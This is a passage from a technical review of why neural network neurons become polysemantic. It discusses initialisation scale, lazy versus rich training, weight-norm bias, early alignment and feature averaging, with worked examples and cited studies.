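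Besides changing the source of the privileged basis, ReLUs on the hidden neurons would prevent two features from sharing a neuron by using opposite signs, because the negative activation would become zero. The factor of 1/2 for benign collisions, and therefore the n^2/(4m) formula, applies only when hidden activations can have either sign. The paper also proposes that features could share a neuron harmlessly if they never appear in the same context and the rest of the network uses the context to tell them apart. This might apply to ordinary networks, but these collisions would have to be counted separately.

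The other cause that Lecomte and colleagues identify is noise in the neurons, which could plausibly replace the penalty. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* that training with noise implicitly adds terms to the loss that make neurons fire sparsely and specialise. In a linear hidden layer, however, the effect depends on the kind of noise. Independent Gaussian noise of equal strength on every neuron has the same distribution after any rotation, so it can't single out the neurons. Noise that adds or subtracts a fixed amount at each neuron can single them out because it lacks this symmetry.

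Shi and colleagues conclude that this work establishes the mechanism in stylised settings, and add that Lecomte and colleagues also observe it in trained models. They caution that polysemantic responses alone aren't enough to identify the cause of the mixing. A list of what each neuron responds to doesn't show how many features the layer represents or the angles between them.

### Steering training with biases and learning rates

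Networks with ReLU neurons and features that do occur together provide more direct evidence that the starting point matters. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) looked for ways to make such networks more monosemantic without losing accuracy.

Their main task used 512 features, each present in 1 out of 64 inputs on average, so a typical input contained eight. A fixed random projection compressed the 512 feature values into 64 numbers. The network had to recover the original features from these numbers, using one layer of ReLU neurons followed by a linear output layer. The ReLU layer usually had 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features.

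This network has more than enough neurons (m = 1,024) for each of its n = 512 features to have its own. But it has only 64 input dimensions (the "embedding dimensions"), so the features already overlap when they reach the neurons. Lecomte's autoencoder has no such bottleneck.

Jermyn and colleagues tested each neuron by turning on one feature at a time. They divided each neuron's largest response by the sum of its positive responses to all features and counted the neuron as monosemantic if the result was above 0.999.

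Changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, produced very different networks with practically the same loss. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had nearly monosemantic neurons. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively concluded that these networks were in separate minima with no path of equal loss between them. With such a path, they would have expected the number of monosemantic neurons to keep drifting after the loss levelled off.

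The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which let them ignore weak interference from other features, while the polysemantic neurons had positive biases. The researchers used this link to influence which kind of neuron formed. They started all the biases near −1, so low that no neuron was active and there was no gradient to learn from. A small weight decay, applied only to the biases, then moved them towards zero until neurons began to activate. The researchers turned the decay off for the second half of training so that the final network would be a minimum of the original loss.

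With this start, the networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, and their loss was comparable to that of the ordinary networks. The starting value didn't matter much as long as it was below about −√p, where p is the probability that a feature is present. For p = 1/64, this is −0.125. Above that, the number of monosemantic neurons dropped quickly.

An L1 penalty on the activations also made these networks more monosemantic, and the best of them had about as many monosemantic neurons as the networks with negative starting biases. In Lecomte's autoencoder, the same type of penalty leads to shared neurons. The results probably differ because these networks have ReLU neurons, which can't represent two features with opposite signs, and because their features can occur together, which increases the error when they share a neuron.

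### What extra neurons did

Jermyn and colleagues also varied the width of the networks, training them with ordinary and with negative starting biases. The loss fell as they added neurons until there was about one per feature, then changed little, but the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising. The share of neurons that were monosemantic peaked at one neuron per feature, though the authors suspect longer training would have raised it in the widest networks.

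The effect of the start on loss depended on the width. With 128 neurons or fewer, there was no visible difference. The more monosemantic networks did slightly worse with 256 to 512 neurons and slightly better above 512. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively interpret polysemanticity as a way of coping with too few neurons. This fits the change at m = n, but it can't fully explain why ordinary networks with 1,024 neurons often didn't reach the slightly better monosemantic solution they had room for.

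Some neurons remained polysemantic even in the cleanest networks, and chance doesn't explain how many. Networks with 32, 64 and 128 embedding dimensions had 33, 65 and 130 of them. Together, these neurons computed a nearly linear function that raised each output slightly in proportion to how strongly its feature seemed to be present. This improves the estimates, because a weak signal might be a real feature or only interference. A linear function of 64 inputs needs about 64 neurons, so the number of polysemantic neurons followed the embedding dimension rather than the width.

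Making features more frequent had a similar effect. With the width fixed at 1,024, the networks became more polysemantic as the average number of features in an input approached the embedding dimension. At an average of about 128 features per input, twice the embedding dimension, almost no neurons were monosemantic. The neurons still outnumbered the features by two to one, so this mixing came from the compressed input rather than from a shortage of neurons.

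These experiments support the idea that initialisation and training can determine whether a network mixes features, but they don't confirm the collision mechanism. For 512 features and 1,024 neurons, n^2/(4m) predicts 64 neurons with two features each. But the polysemantic neurons that Jermyn and colleagues found typically responded to most of the features, and they couldn't work out what these neurons were doing in the most polysemantic networks. They also didn't check whether features that shared a neuron after training had started out with large weights on it.

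In a harder version of the task, the network had to output the absolute value of each feature, and the minima no longer had the same loss. These networks had 2,048 neurons, twice the 1,024 needed to give each feature two neurons. The more monosemantic networks had lower losses, so the polysemantic ones had reached worse solutions despite the extra room. Starting the biases near −1 wasn't enough to prevent this, but it worked when the biases also moved towards zero more slowly. This is probably because the task takes longer to learn, and the biases would otherwise leave the useful range before the network reached the monosemantic solution.

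## The scale of the initial weights

Whether two features collide on a neuron depends on the random draw of the starting weights, while the scale of those weights influences how much the hidden layer changes during training. If the weights start out large, a network can fit its data perfectly while its neurons stay close to their random starting state, in which nearly all of them are polysemantic.

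### Lazy and rich training

The smallest example has one input x and two weights, u and v. The output is (u^2 − v^2) x. Both weights start at α, so the output starts at zero, and fitting the training data requires u^2 − v^2 = 1. If the steps of gradient descent are very small, the product uv stays at α^2, because v shrinks by the same factor as u grows. The final weights therefore follow from uv = α^2 and u^2 − v^2 = 1.

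With α = 10, u ends at 10.025 and v at 9.975, so each weight moves by only 0.25%. With α = 0.1, u grows tenfold to 1.00, while v shrinks tenfold to 0.01. Both runs fit the data perfectly. The large weights hardly move because the output is so sensitive to them that a tiny change is enough to fit the data.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the name lazy training to cases where a network behaves throughout training like its linearisation, the straight-line approximation of how its outputs depend on its weights near the starting point. In rich training, also called feature learning, the network leaves this approximation behind and its hidden features adapt to the task. For squared error, training is lazy if this number is far below 1:

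κ = (distance from the initial output to the target) × (curvature) / (slope)^2

The slope is how fast the output changes with the weights, and the curvature is how fast the slope changes. In the two-weight example, κ is 1/(4α^2), which is 0.0025 for α = 10 and 25 for α = 0.1.

Multiplying a network's output by a large constant also makes training lazy, as long as the initial output stays near zero. The constant multiplies both the slope and the curvature, so κ falls in proportion. Researchers often keep the initial output at zero by pairing each neuron with a copy that has the opposite output weight.

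Chizat and colleagues demonstrated both kinds of training on networks with 20 ReLU neurons, using 15 two-dimensional data points labelled by a "teacher" network with three neurons. The neurons moved a long way and lined up with the teacher's three directions when the initial weights were small, but barely moved when they were large. The training loss was close to zero both times. In a larger version with 100 input dimensions, 1,000 training points and 50 neurons, the error on new data rose with the initialisation scale until it levelled off at the error of the linearised network.

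In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-dimensional experiment with 200 neurons, changing the output multiplier instead of the weights. A multiplier of 0.1 gave rich training and one of 30 gave lazy training.

Width also matters, because when many neurons contribute to an output, each needs to change only a little. Under the standard initialisation, where the variance of each weight is inversely proportional to the size of the previous layer, networks become lazy as all layers grow towards infinite width. Simon and colleagues explain that wide networks can still learn features if the final layer's weights shrink in proportion to the width rather than to its square root. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) found that the change from rich to lazy in certain two-layer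 linear networks depends on α^2 m, where α is the typical size of a weight and m is the width. Adding neurons without shrinking the weights therefore gives the features more room but makes the network less likely to rearrange them.

### Why a lazy network stays mixed

Suppose a ReLU neuron without a bias receives n features through random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative. If one feature is active at a time, the neuron responds to about half of them. The probability that it responds to exactly one is n/2^n, which is 16% for five features and practically zero for 100. Lazy training changes each weight by a small fraction of its size, so the neuron still responds to nearly the same features afterwards. Adding neurons doesn't prevent this mixing, because the new neurons are random mixtures too.

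Random feature directions overlap less as the network gets wider. Two random directions in m dimensions have a mean squared cosine of 1/m, so each of n features has a capacity of about 1/(1 + (n − 1)/m). For 100 features, this is 0.50 with 100 neurons, 0.91 with 1,000 and 0.99 with 10,000. A wide lazy network can thus have almost perpendicular features and almost no monosemantic neurons, much like the pair of features rotated by 45 degrees.

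This is an inference from how little the weights move, since Chizat and colleagues didn't count polysemantic neurons. They did measure the share of neurons that were active on the same inputs before and after training, which averaged 100% in deliberately linearised image classifiers.

It is less clear how much of this applies to networks that people use in practice. A widened version of the image classifier VGG-11 reached 89.7% accuracy on new images from the CIFAR-10 dataset with ordinary training, but only 61.7% when linearised. However, the linearised network reached only 61.0% even on its training images, so the comparison is not between two perfect fits. Chizat and colleagues conclude that networks with good performance are far from the lazy limit. By contrast, Woodworth and colleagues report that standard initialisations were right on the edge of the lazy regime in their experiments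 with deep nonlinear networks. A network partway to the lazy limit could keep some of its random mixture and replace the rest.

Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a narrower task, may be a more common case of lazy training. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models stay close to their linearisation during fine-tuning. If they do, fine-tuning would mostly preserve the mixture of features that the original training produced.

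### An exact result for a simple network

The two-weight example extends to any number of inputs. In a diagonal linear network, each input x_i has its own pair of weights, u_i and v_i, and the output is

β_1 x_1 + … + β_n x_n, where β_i = u_i^2 − v_i^2

This is ordinary linear regression with an unusual way of writing the coefficients. All the weights start at α, so every coefficient starts at zero. With fewer training examples than inputs, many sets of coefficients usually fit perfectly. Woodworth and colleagues proved that if gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one that minimises

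Q_α(β) = α^2 Σ_i q(β_i / α^2), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z^2) + z arcsinh(z/2)

Q_α is thus an exact formula for the implicit bias of gradient flow in this network.

The formula comes from how the weights grow. At any time, u_i = α e^(g_i) and v_i = α e^(−g_i), where g_i is the accumulated push on coefficient i. This push is a weighted sum of input i's values in the training examples, with the same weighting for every input. So β_i = 2α^2 sinh(2g_i), or equivalently arcsinh(β_i / 2α^2) = 2g_i. A perfect fit minimises a convex penalty such as this one exactly when the penalty's slopes, one per coefficient, form a weighted sum of the training examples. A penalty with slope arcsinh(β_i / 2α^2) meets this condition, and integrating that slope gives Q_α.

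When α is large, β_i/α^2 is small and q(z) is approximately z^2/4, so gradient flow finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. When α is very small, q(z) grows roughly as |z| log |z|, and the penalty becomes proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Minimising this sum favours solutions that use few inputs.

For example, take a single training example with inputs x = (2, 1) and target y = 2. Any coefficients with 2β_1 + β_2 = 2 fit it perfectly. Since the first input is twice as large as the second, the push on its coefficient is also twice as large, so

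arcsinh(β_1 / 2α^2) = 2 arcsinh(β_2 / 2α^2)

Solving the two equations together gives the coefficients for any initialisation scale:

| Initialisation scale (α) | First coefficient | Second coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of large α | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 |
| Limit of small α | 1 | 0 |

The solution (0.8, 0.4) has a smaller sum of squares than (1, 0), 0.8 compared with 1, but a larger sum of absolute values, 1.2 compared with 1.

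The small-scale limit can be much harder to reach than in this table's example. If the inputs were (2, 1.8) instead, α would have to be about 10^−10 to bring the second coefficient down to 0.01. Woodworth and colleagues show that for some problems, α has to be exponentially small before the solution comes close to this limit, while a moderately large α is enough to come close to the large-scale limit. In diagonal networks with three or more layers of weights, the small-scale limit is the same, but gradient flow approaches it much faster as α shrinks.

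The difference matters for performance on new data. If only r of the n inputs affect the target, the small-scale solution needs a number of examples roughly proportional to r log n, while the large-scale solution needs a number proportional to n.

If both weights of the second input start twice as large as those of the first, the large-scale solution changes from (0.8, 0.4) to (0.5, 1), so the less informative input gets the larger coefficient. In the small-scale limit, the solution is still (1, 0). The relative sizes of the initial weights therefore affect the function the network learns when the weights start large, but not when they start sufficiently small.

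### What the diagonal network leaves out

The theorem is about which inputs the network uses, so it doesn't show that small initial weights make neurons mix fewer features. Each hidden unit of a diagonal network is connected to just one input, so it is monosemantic at any initialisation scale, and training can't change this.

The result is quite different if every hidden neuron is connected to both inputs. Suppose the network is linear, with a single output and tiny initial weights, and is trained on the same example, x = (2, 1) and y = 2. Gradient descent changes each neuron's incoming weights only in proportion to x. In every neuron that contributes noticeably to the output, the weight on the first input therefore ends up twice as large as the weight on the second, and the function is again 0.8x_1 + 0.4x_2. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) note in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes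 Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* that fully connected linear networks with one output have the same implicit bias in the rich and lazy regimes.

The hidden layer does depend on the scale, however. With large initial weights, each neuron keeps its own random ratio between its weights on the two inputs. All the neurons have the same ratio when the initial weights are tiny, so the two features point in the same direction and overlap completely, even if the layer has thousands of neurons. In this case, rich training produces more overlap than lazy training.

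### Early alignment

Something similar happens in networks with ReLU neurons. Suppose the output is the sum of a_j ReLU(w_j · x) over all neurons j, where w_j contains the neuron's incoming weights and a_j is its output weight. While all the weights are tiny, the network's output is almost zero, so its error on each training example is simply that example's target. The incoming weights of neuron j then change at the rate

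a_j D_j

where D_j is the sum of y x over the training examples (x, y) on which neuron j is active. This direction doesn't depend on the other neurons. Neurons that are active on the same examples all have the same D_j, so they turn towards the same direction, or away from it if their output weights are negative. Maennel and colleagues described this early alignment in 2018, and Boursier and Flammarion have also studied it.

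The alignment happens before the weights are large enough to affect the output much. The smaller the initial weights, the longer this phase lasts and the more closely the neurons line up.

Two one-hot training examples, both with a target of 1, show how this can merge features. Among the neurons with positive output weights, some start with positive weights on both features and are active on both examples. Their D_j is (1, 1), and they turn towards the direction (0.71, 0.71). Others start with a positive weight on only one feature, so their D_j is (1, 0) or (0, 1), and they become monosemantic.

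The mixed neurons grow faster, because the weights grow exponentially at a rate equal to the length of D_j, which is 1.41 for the mixed neurons and 1 for the monosemantic ones. If all the weights start at about a millionth, the monosemantic neurons have reached only about 0.02 when the mixed ones reach 1. The mixed neurons then already produce the correct output on both examples, so the error disappears and the growth stops. If the weights started at 0.1, the monosemantic neurons would have reached about 0.5 by then, and both kinds would contribute to the solution. In this example, smaller initial weights make the mixing more complete, although two neurons would be enough to keep the features apart. Researchers call it feature averaging when a neuron's weights point along the average of several features.

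The targets matter as much as the scale. If feature 2 has a target of −1 instead, D_j for a neuron active on both examples is (1, −1). With a positive output weight, training then increases the neuron's weight on feature 1 and decreases its weight on feature 2 until the neuron stops responding to feature 2. Small initial weights now produce monosemantic neurons. When Chizat and colleagues trained networks from small weights, the neurons likewise learned the teacher's directions.

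The merged neuron arguably isn't mixing features, because a task with equal targets only requires the network to detect whether either feature is present. On this view, the network has learned a single feature, "feature 1 or feature 2". One therefore can't tell from a neuron's responses alone whether training failed to separate two features or the task didn't require separating them.

### Large weights in one layer and small weights in another

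The initial weights discussed so far were either large in all layers or small in all layers. According to Anguita and colleagues, several earlier papers showed that the relative scale of the layers' initial weights also shifts training between lazy and rich. These include 2024 papers by Kunin and colleagues and by Dominé and colleagues.

A single linear neuron with incoming weight w and output weight a shows why. Its output is a w x, and fitting the data requires a w = 1. Very small gradient steps keep a^2 − w^2 constant. If a starts at 10 and w at 0, the final incoming weight is about 0.1 and the output weight stays at about 10. With many inputs, training then determines the entire direction of the incoming weights. If w starts at 10 and a at 0, the incoming weight stays at about 10, and only the output weight adapts. Both starts have the same total size and initial output, and both end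 with the same function, but only the first learns a hidden feature.

The hidden weight moves by just 0.1 in the first case, so the absolute change in weights is a poor measure of feature learning. Feature learning depends on the size of the change relative to the starting value.

Nakamuta and Teramae (2026), in *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations*, calculated this ratio exactly for an infinitely wide two-layer linear network with as many outputs as inputs. The variance of the hidden activations along each input direction has two parts, one present at the start and one that learning adds. At the end of training, the learned part divided by the initial part is

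R = (S / 2σ_w^2) (√(1 + 4g^2/S^2) − 1)

Here σ_w^2 is the variance of the initial first-layer weights, and S is the sum of the initial variances of both layers. The number g combines the strength of the target along that direction with a constant that divides the network's output.

With S = 2 and g = 1, equal variances in the two layers give a ratio of 0.41, so the random part is still larger. If the first layer has only 1% of the total variance, the ratio is 21 and the learned part dominates. If it has 99%, the ratio is 0.21. Small initial weights in the first layer and large ones in the second are therefore the best combination for replacing the random mixture. This result doesn't extend to individual neurons, because this linear network has no privileged basis.

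The relative scale can also have effects that appear only when a network trains on a second task. Anguita and colleagues studied this in diagonal networks. The relative scale did not change the function the network learned in the first task, but it changed the hidden weights behind that function, as in the single-neuron example, where an incoming weight of either 0.1 or 10 gave the same output. Training on the second task starts from these weights, so they affect which solution the network reaches. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layer allowed the network to reuse features from the first task and still adapt them. The same settings also affected performance in image classifiers and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic. This is evidence that relative scale matters in realistic networks, but not that it determines how many features share a neuron.

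### Rich and lazy networks on curved inputs

*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino, 2025) compares the two regimes on a task whose relevant input variables are known. Each input consists of two angles, and the network receives the cosine and sine of each. The possible inputs form a curved surface, a torus. The target is the exclusive or (XOR) of whether the first angle is in the upper half of its circle and whether the second angle is in the upper half of its own, so it depends only on the sines.

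The networks had 100 hidden neurons, far more than the four inputs. Brandon and colleagues varied the size of the initial weights and left out part of the torus during training. Rich and lazy networks both learned the task, but only the rich ones gave correct answers on the omitted part. Across ten random starts, the rich networks also had lower-dimensional hidden activity.

In the rich networks, the weights on the two cosine inputs were close to zero. The lazy networks still represented all four inputs, along random and nearly perpendicular directions. This is expected with 100 random neurons, where the cosine similarity between two directions is typically about 0.1.

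Rich training therefore removed irrelevant inputs, but Brandon and colleagues didn't test whether individual neurons responded to one angle or both. Their summary of the weights can't show this because it contains only the lengths and inner products of the input directions. In a network with a single hidden layer, some neurons would have to respond to both angles. If each neuron responded to only one, the output before the final threshold would be a function of the first angle plus a function of the second, and no such sum can compute XOR. The task therefore requires some mixing in such a network, whatever the number of neurons or the initialisation scale.

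In a simpler task that they analysed, the features overlap completely. They calculated the weights that a linear network learns from small initial weights when it has to output whether both angles are in the upper half (AND). The cosines get no learned weight, and the two sines get identical weights in every neuron, so the network merges the two relevant inputs into a single direction.

### Feature learning without generalisation

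A hidden layer can change a lot during training without learning anything useful. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, tested this by training networks on correct labels and on randomly shuffled ones. Since shuffled labels contain no pattern that carries over to new data, a measure of useful feature learning should differ between the two sets of networks.

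One of their measures is how much the network's tangent kernel changes during training. The tangent kernel records, for each pair of inputs, how similarly the two outputs respond to changes in the weights. It stays fixed in lazy training, so a large change indicates rich training. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, this measure didn't distinguish training on correct labels from training on shuffled ones.

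For fully connected networks trained on staircase functions, which build up complicated products of inputs from simpler ones, the measure did separate correct from shuffled labels once there were about 3,000 training examples. But the difference vanished when Göring and colleagues multiplied the network's output by 100, although the error on new data hardly changed. A measure of how few directions in the last hidden layer account for the network's output also failed to separate correct from shuffled labels in either type of task.

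They also measured feature dimensionality, the quantity called capacity above, in four-layer networks with 2,000 neurons per layer:

| Training examples | Test loss, correct labels | Test loss, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| 20,000 | 0.0000002 | 6.4 |

With 100 examples, the distributions of feature dimensionality looked alike for correct and shuffled labels. With 20,000, they differed, and one was sparse, meaning that a few features had substantial dimensionality and most had almost none. The paper's text attributes this sparse pattern to the correct labels, but a figure caption attributes it to the shuffled ones, so it is unclear which labels produced it. The distribution also depended strongly on the output multiplier.

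These experiments weren't about polysemantic neurons, but they limit what one can conclude from rich training. If the hidden layer changes a lot, any remaining mixture is probably not left over from the random start. The network may still have learned a new mixture, and with shuffled labels it may have built that mixture from memorised examples rather than features of the data.

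## Why a smaller weight norm can merge features

Rich training replaces the random starting mixture with learned features, but these can be mixtures too. One possible cause is that, among networks that fit the data equally well, training often produces one with a small weight norm (the square root of the sum of all squared weights). Using one neuron for several features sometimes gives a smaller norm than using a separate neuron for each.

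### Training continues after a perfect score

A network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep changing for two reasons. One is weight decay, which goes on shrinking the weights. The other is the loss. For an example with label y = 1 or −1 and network output f, the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−yf)). The product yf is the example's margin, which is positive if the classification is correct. The loss falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so there is always something left to improve. The same is true of cross-entropy, the usual loss for more than two classes. (With squared error and no weight decay, training stops once the outputs equal the targets.)

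Scaling up the weights increases the margins without changing any classification. A fairer measure is the normalised margin, which is the smallest margin in the dataset after rescaling the weights to norm 1. Gradient descent tends to increase the normalised margin too. If two examples have margins of 5 and 6, the first has about 2.7 times the loss of the second. Once the outputs have grown fourfold, the margins are 20 and 24, and the first has about 55 times the loss. Training therefore concentrates increasingly on the examples with the smallest margins.

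*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that a linear classifier trained in this way approaches the direction with the largest margin, though only at a logarithmic rate. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the idea to networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, such as ReLU networks without biases. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee perfect training accuracy, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. Any direction the weights converge to satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin, but it may not give the largest margin. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) obtained a stronger result for infinitely wide networks with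 one hidden layer, where the learned classifier solves a convex max-margin problem, which has no inferior local optima.

The process can be very slow. When Lyu and Li trained image classifiers on MNIST handwritten digits with a constant learning rate, the normalised margin had reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data and was still rising. Increasing the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012 in the same number of passes.

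Finding the largest margin for a given norm is the same problem as finding the smallest norm that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Weight decay and margin maximisation therefore both favour networks that fit the training examples with a small weight norm.

### The cost of a ReLU neuron

A ReLU neuron with incoming weights w and output weight a contributes a ReLU(w · x) to the output. Multiplying w by a positive number c and dividing a by c leaves this contribution unchanged, but it does change the squared weights. With the factor of 1/2 that is customary for weight decay, they cost

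(c^2 |w|^2 + a^2/c^2) / 2

This penalty exceeds |a||w| by (c|w| − |a|/c)^2 / 2, which is zero when the rescaled incoming and output weights have equal norms. The smallest penalty a neuron can have without changing what it computes is therefore |a||w|, and the smallest penalty for a layer is the sum of |a_j||w_j| over its neurons.

This identity goes back at least to *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014), which noted that weight decay in an infinitely wide two-layer network amounts to an L1 penalty on the top layer. *PathProx* (2022) shows that any network that minimises a loss with weight decay must have balanced neurons of this kind. With several outputs, |a| becomes the length of the neuron's vector of output weights, as in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023).

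The cost tends to remove whole neurons because it is a sum of products rather than of their squares. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (Parhi and Nowak, 2023) describes the resulting solutions as sparse because the weights of many neurons are zero. Sparsity here refers to the number of active neurons, and the cost does not prevent each remaining neuron from responding to many features.

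The penalty depends on the directions of the neurons rather than their number. Splitting a neuron into two copies with half the output weight each doesn't change the total, but using two different directions can make it larger than necessary. Suppose two neurons have output weights of 1 and incoming weights w_1 and w_2, and are active on the same inputs. One neuron with an output weight of 1 and incoming weights w_1 + w_2 can replace both, and |w_1 + w_2| is smaller than |w_1| + |w_2| unless the two directions are the same.

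### A merger that saves weight

Suppose there are k one-hot inputs, each with its own feature, and the network must output 1 for all of them. Let each neuron's penalty be the norm of its incoming weights times the size of its output weight. A network with one neuron per feature has k neurons with a penalty of 1 each, so the total is k. A single neuron with an incoming weight of 1 from every feature also gives the correct outputs. Its incoming weights have norm √k and its output weight is 1, so its penalty is only √k.

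The saving comes from the output weights. Before balancing, both networks have k incoming weights of size 1, but the separate neurons need k output weights while the merged neuron needs one. Partial mergers save less, as these costs for 16 features show:

| Features per neuron | Active neurons | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 16 | 1 | 4 |

At any width, the sum of |a_j| |w_j| over all neurons is at least √k. The k outputs must add up to k. Neuron j contributes at most |a_j| times the sum of its positive incoming weights, and that sum is at most √k |w_j|. So k is at most √k times the sum of |a_j| |w_j|, which gives the bound. To reach this minimum, every active neuron must have the same positive weight on all k features. A layer of 1,000 neurons can therefore reach it with any number of them active, as long as each active neuron responds to every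 feature.

If the features are never negative, the merged neuron also computes the same function as the separate ones, even when several features are active. The merger therefore doesn't increase the loss when features occur together, unlike a collision in the one-hot autoencoder. The networks can differ when a feature is negative. For the input (1, −1), the merged neuron receives and outputs 0, while the separate neurons output a total of 1 because the ReLU sets the negative value to 0.

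Training may not reach the merged solution, even though its loss is lower, because the result also depends on the starting weights. When two separate neurons are trained with squared error and weight decay of strength λ, the decay pulls both outputs slightly below 1, to 1 − λ. If each neuron starts with a small positive weight on the other's feature, the remaining error pushes that weight up at a rate of about λ, and both neurons become mixed over a time of order 1/λ. But if these weights start out negative, each neuron is inactive on the other's feature and gets no gradient from it. Weight decay then only shrinks the negative weights towards zero, and the neurons stay monosemantic.

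### When the outputs must tell the features apart

The merged neuron works because the task doesn't require the network to distinguish between the features. If the network instead had k outputs and had to turn on output i for feature i, a single neuron with equal weights on all the features would be useless, because its activation is the same whichever feature is active.

Mixing then has no cost advantage at all. Let v_j be the vector of output weights of neuron j. When feature i is on, output i must be 1, and adding up these k correct outputs gives

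k = Σ_j v_j · ReLU(w_j) ≤ Σ_j |v_j||w_j|

with the ReLU applied to each entry of w_j. The cost is therefore at least k, which is exactly what one neuron per feature costs.

It is also the only kind of solution with a weight norm that small. Reaching the minimum requires every v_j to point in the same direction as w_j, with no negative weights. If a neuron had positive weights on two features, each feature would also activate the other's output, and no other neuron could cancel the error, because none has negative output weights. Every active neuron must therefore be monosemantic. This argument requires ReLUs on the hidden neurons and none on the outputs. The one-hot autoencoder had ReLUs only on the outputs, and two features could share a neuron by using opposite signs without increasing the weight norm.

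The same penalty on the same inputs can therefore favour completely mixed or completely unmixed neurons, depending on the targets. Features can merge even if their targets differ, as long as one output weight can work for both. For example, with a single output and targets of 1 and 3, a neuron with incoming weights 1 and 3 has a penalty of √10, or about 3.16, compared with 4 for separate neurons. One output weight can't work for both features if one target is positive and the other negative, because a ReLU neuron's contribution always has the sign of its output weight.

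### Merging without weight decay

Small initial weights can lead to the same solutions without any penalty. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion proved this in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022) for training inputs at right angles to one another, such as one-hot inputs. Their network has one hidden ReLU layer and one output, and is trained on squared error by gradient flow. Each neuron starts balanced, with a random sign for its output weight. If the initial weights are small enough, the training error goes to zero. As the initial scale shrinks towards zero, the final network approaches a perfect fit with the smallest possible norm.

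That fit is equivalent to a network with two neurons. One responds to the inputs with positive targets, and its incoming weights point along the sum of these inputs, each multiplied by its target. The other does the same for the negative targets. With four one-hot inputs and targets 1, 2, 2 and −1, the first neuron's weights are proportional to (1, 2, 2, 0) and the second responds only to the last input. The total penalty is 3 + 1 = 4, compared with 6 for four separate neurons.

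During early alignment, the neurons turn towards these directions. The group of neurons whose examples have larger targets overall then grows until it fits them, while the other neurons stay near zero. After a long plateau, the second group grows and fits the remaining examples. In an experiment with two training examples and 60 neurons, the loss started to fall after about 5,000 steps, stalled, and fell again around step 11,000.

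Gradient flow can reach this minimum only if, at the start, at least one neuron with a positive output weight is active on all the positive examples and at least one with a negative output weight is active on all the negative examples. With 20 positive examples, only about one random neuron in two million meets the first condition, so the width needed grows exponentially with the number of examples. Boursier and colleagues expect a narrower network to still fit the data, but with a larger norm and more distinct neurons. In this setting, extra neurons therefore make complete merging more likely.

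The proof requires the inputs to be orthogonal, meaning at right angles to each other. Otherwise, neurons can change direction while they grow, as Boursier and colleagues saw in experiments. For some high-dimensional data that wasn't exactly orthogonal, they still found a solution close to a two-neuron network. They also cite evidence that the preference for a small norm may not hold for leaky ReLUs, which let a fraction of each negative value through.

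### Feature averaging

One-hot inputs have no noise, and each training example is its own feature. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studied a more realistic case in which many noisy examples share a feature. Its data form k clusters in d dimensions. The cluster centres are at right angles to one another and have length √d, and each example is a centre plus random noise. Some clusters belong to the positive class and the rest to the negative class, and the network only has to predict the class.

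The number of ReLU neurons in the hidden layer is proportional to k. A network could therefore represent the clusters separately, with one neuron per cluster and a negative bias to filter out the noise. Li and colleagues call this feature decoupling. They proved that gradient descent from small weights leads to feature averaging instead. After training, every neuron with a positive output weight has incoming weights close to an equal mixture of all the positive cluster centres. Neurons with negative output weights mix the negative centres in the same way. The network still classifies new examples almost perfectly.

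The theorem includes no weight decay and keeps the output weights fixed, so the saving on output weights can't explain the averaging. A small norm still favours averaging in this setting. Suppose there are k neurons with output weights fixed at 1/k, and k one-hot inputs that all need an output of 1. If each neuron handles a separate feature, it needs an incoming weight of k, and the squared incoming weights add up to k^3. If every neuron instead has a weight of 1 on every feature, the sum is only k^2. Li and colleagues didn't use this argument. Their proof follows the training steps directly and describes the network after a finite time, so it doesn't require the network to have reached a margin-maximising limit.

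Averaging makes the network less robust. A disturbance that subtracts a little of every positive centre and adds a little of every negative one affects all the terms in the averaged neurons at once. If we ignore noise, 1/k of each centre is enough to bring an example to the decision boundary, and this disturbance has length √(d/k). A decoupled network is much more robust because its neurons don't respond to small or negative amounts of the other clusters, so it can withstand disturbances with a length of order √d. In the synthetic experiments, with d = 3,072 and k = 10, these lengths are about 18 and 55, the second only up to a constant factor.

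The result changed when Li and colleagues trained the network with labels that identified each example's cluster instead of just its class. They proved that each neuron then aligned with a single cluster centre. Summing the predicted probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracting those of the negative clusters gave a two-class classifier with the best possible robustness, up to a constant factor.

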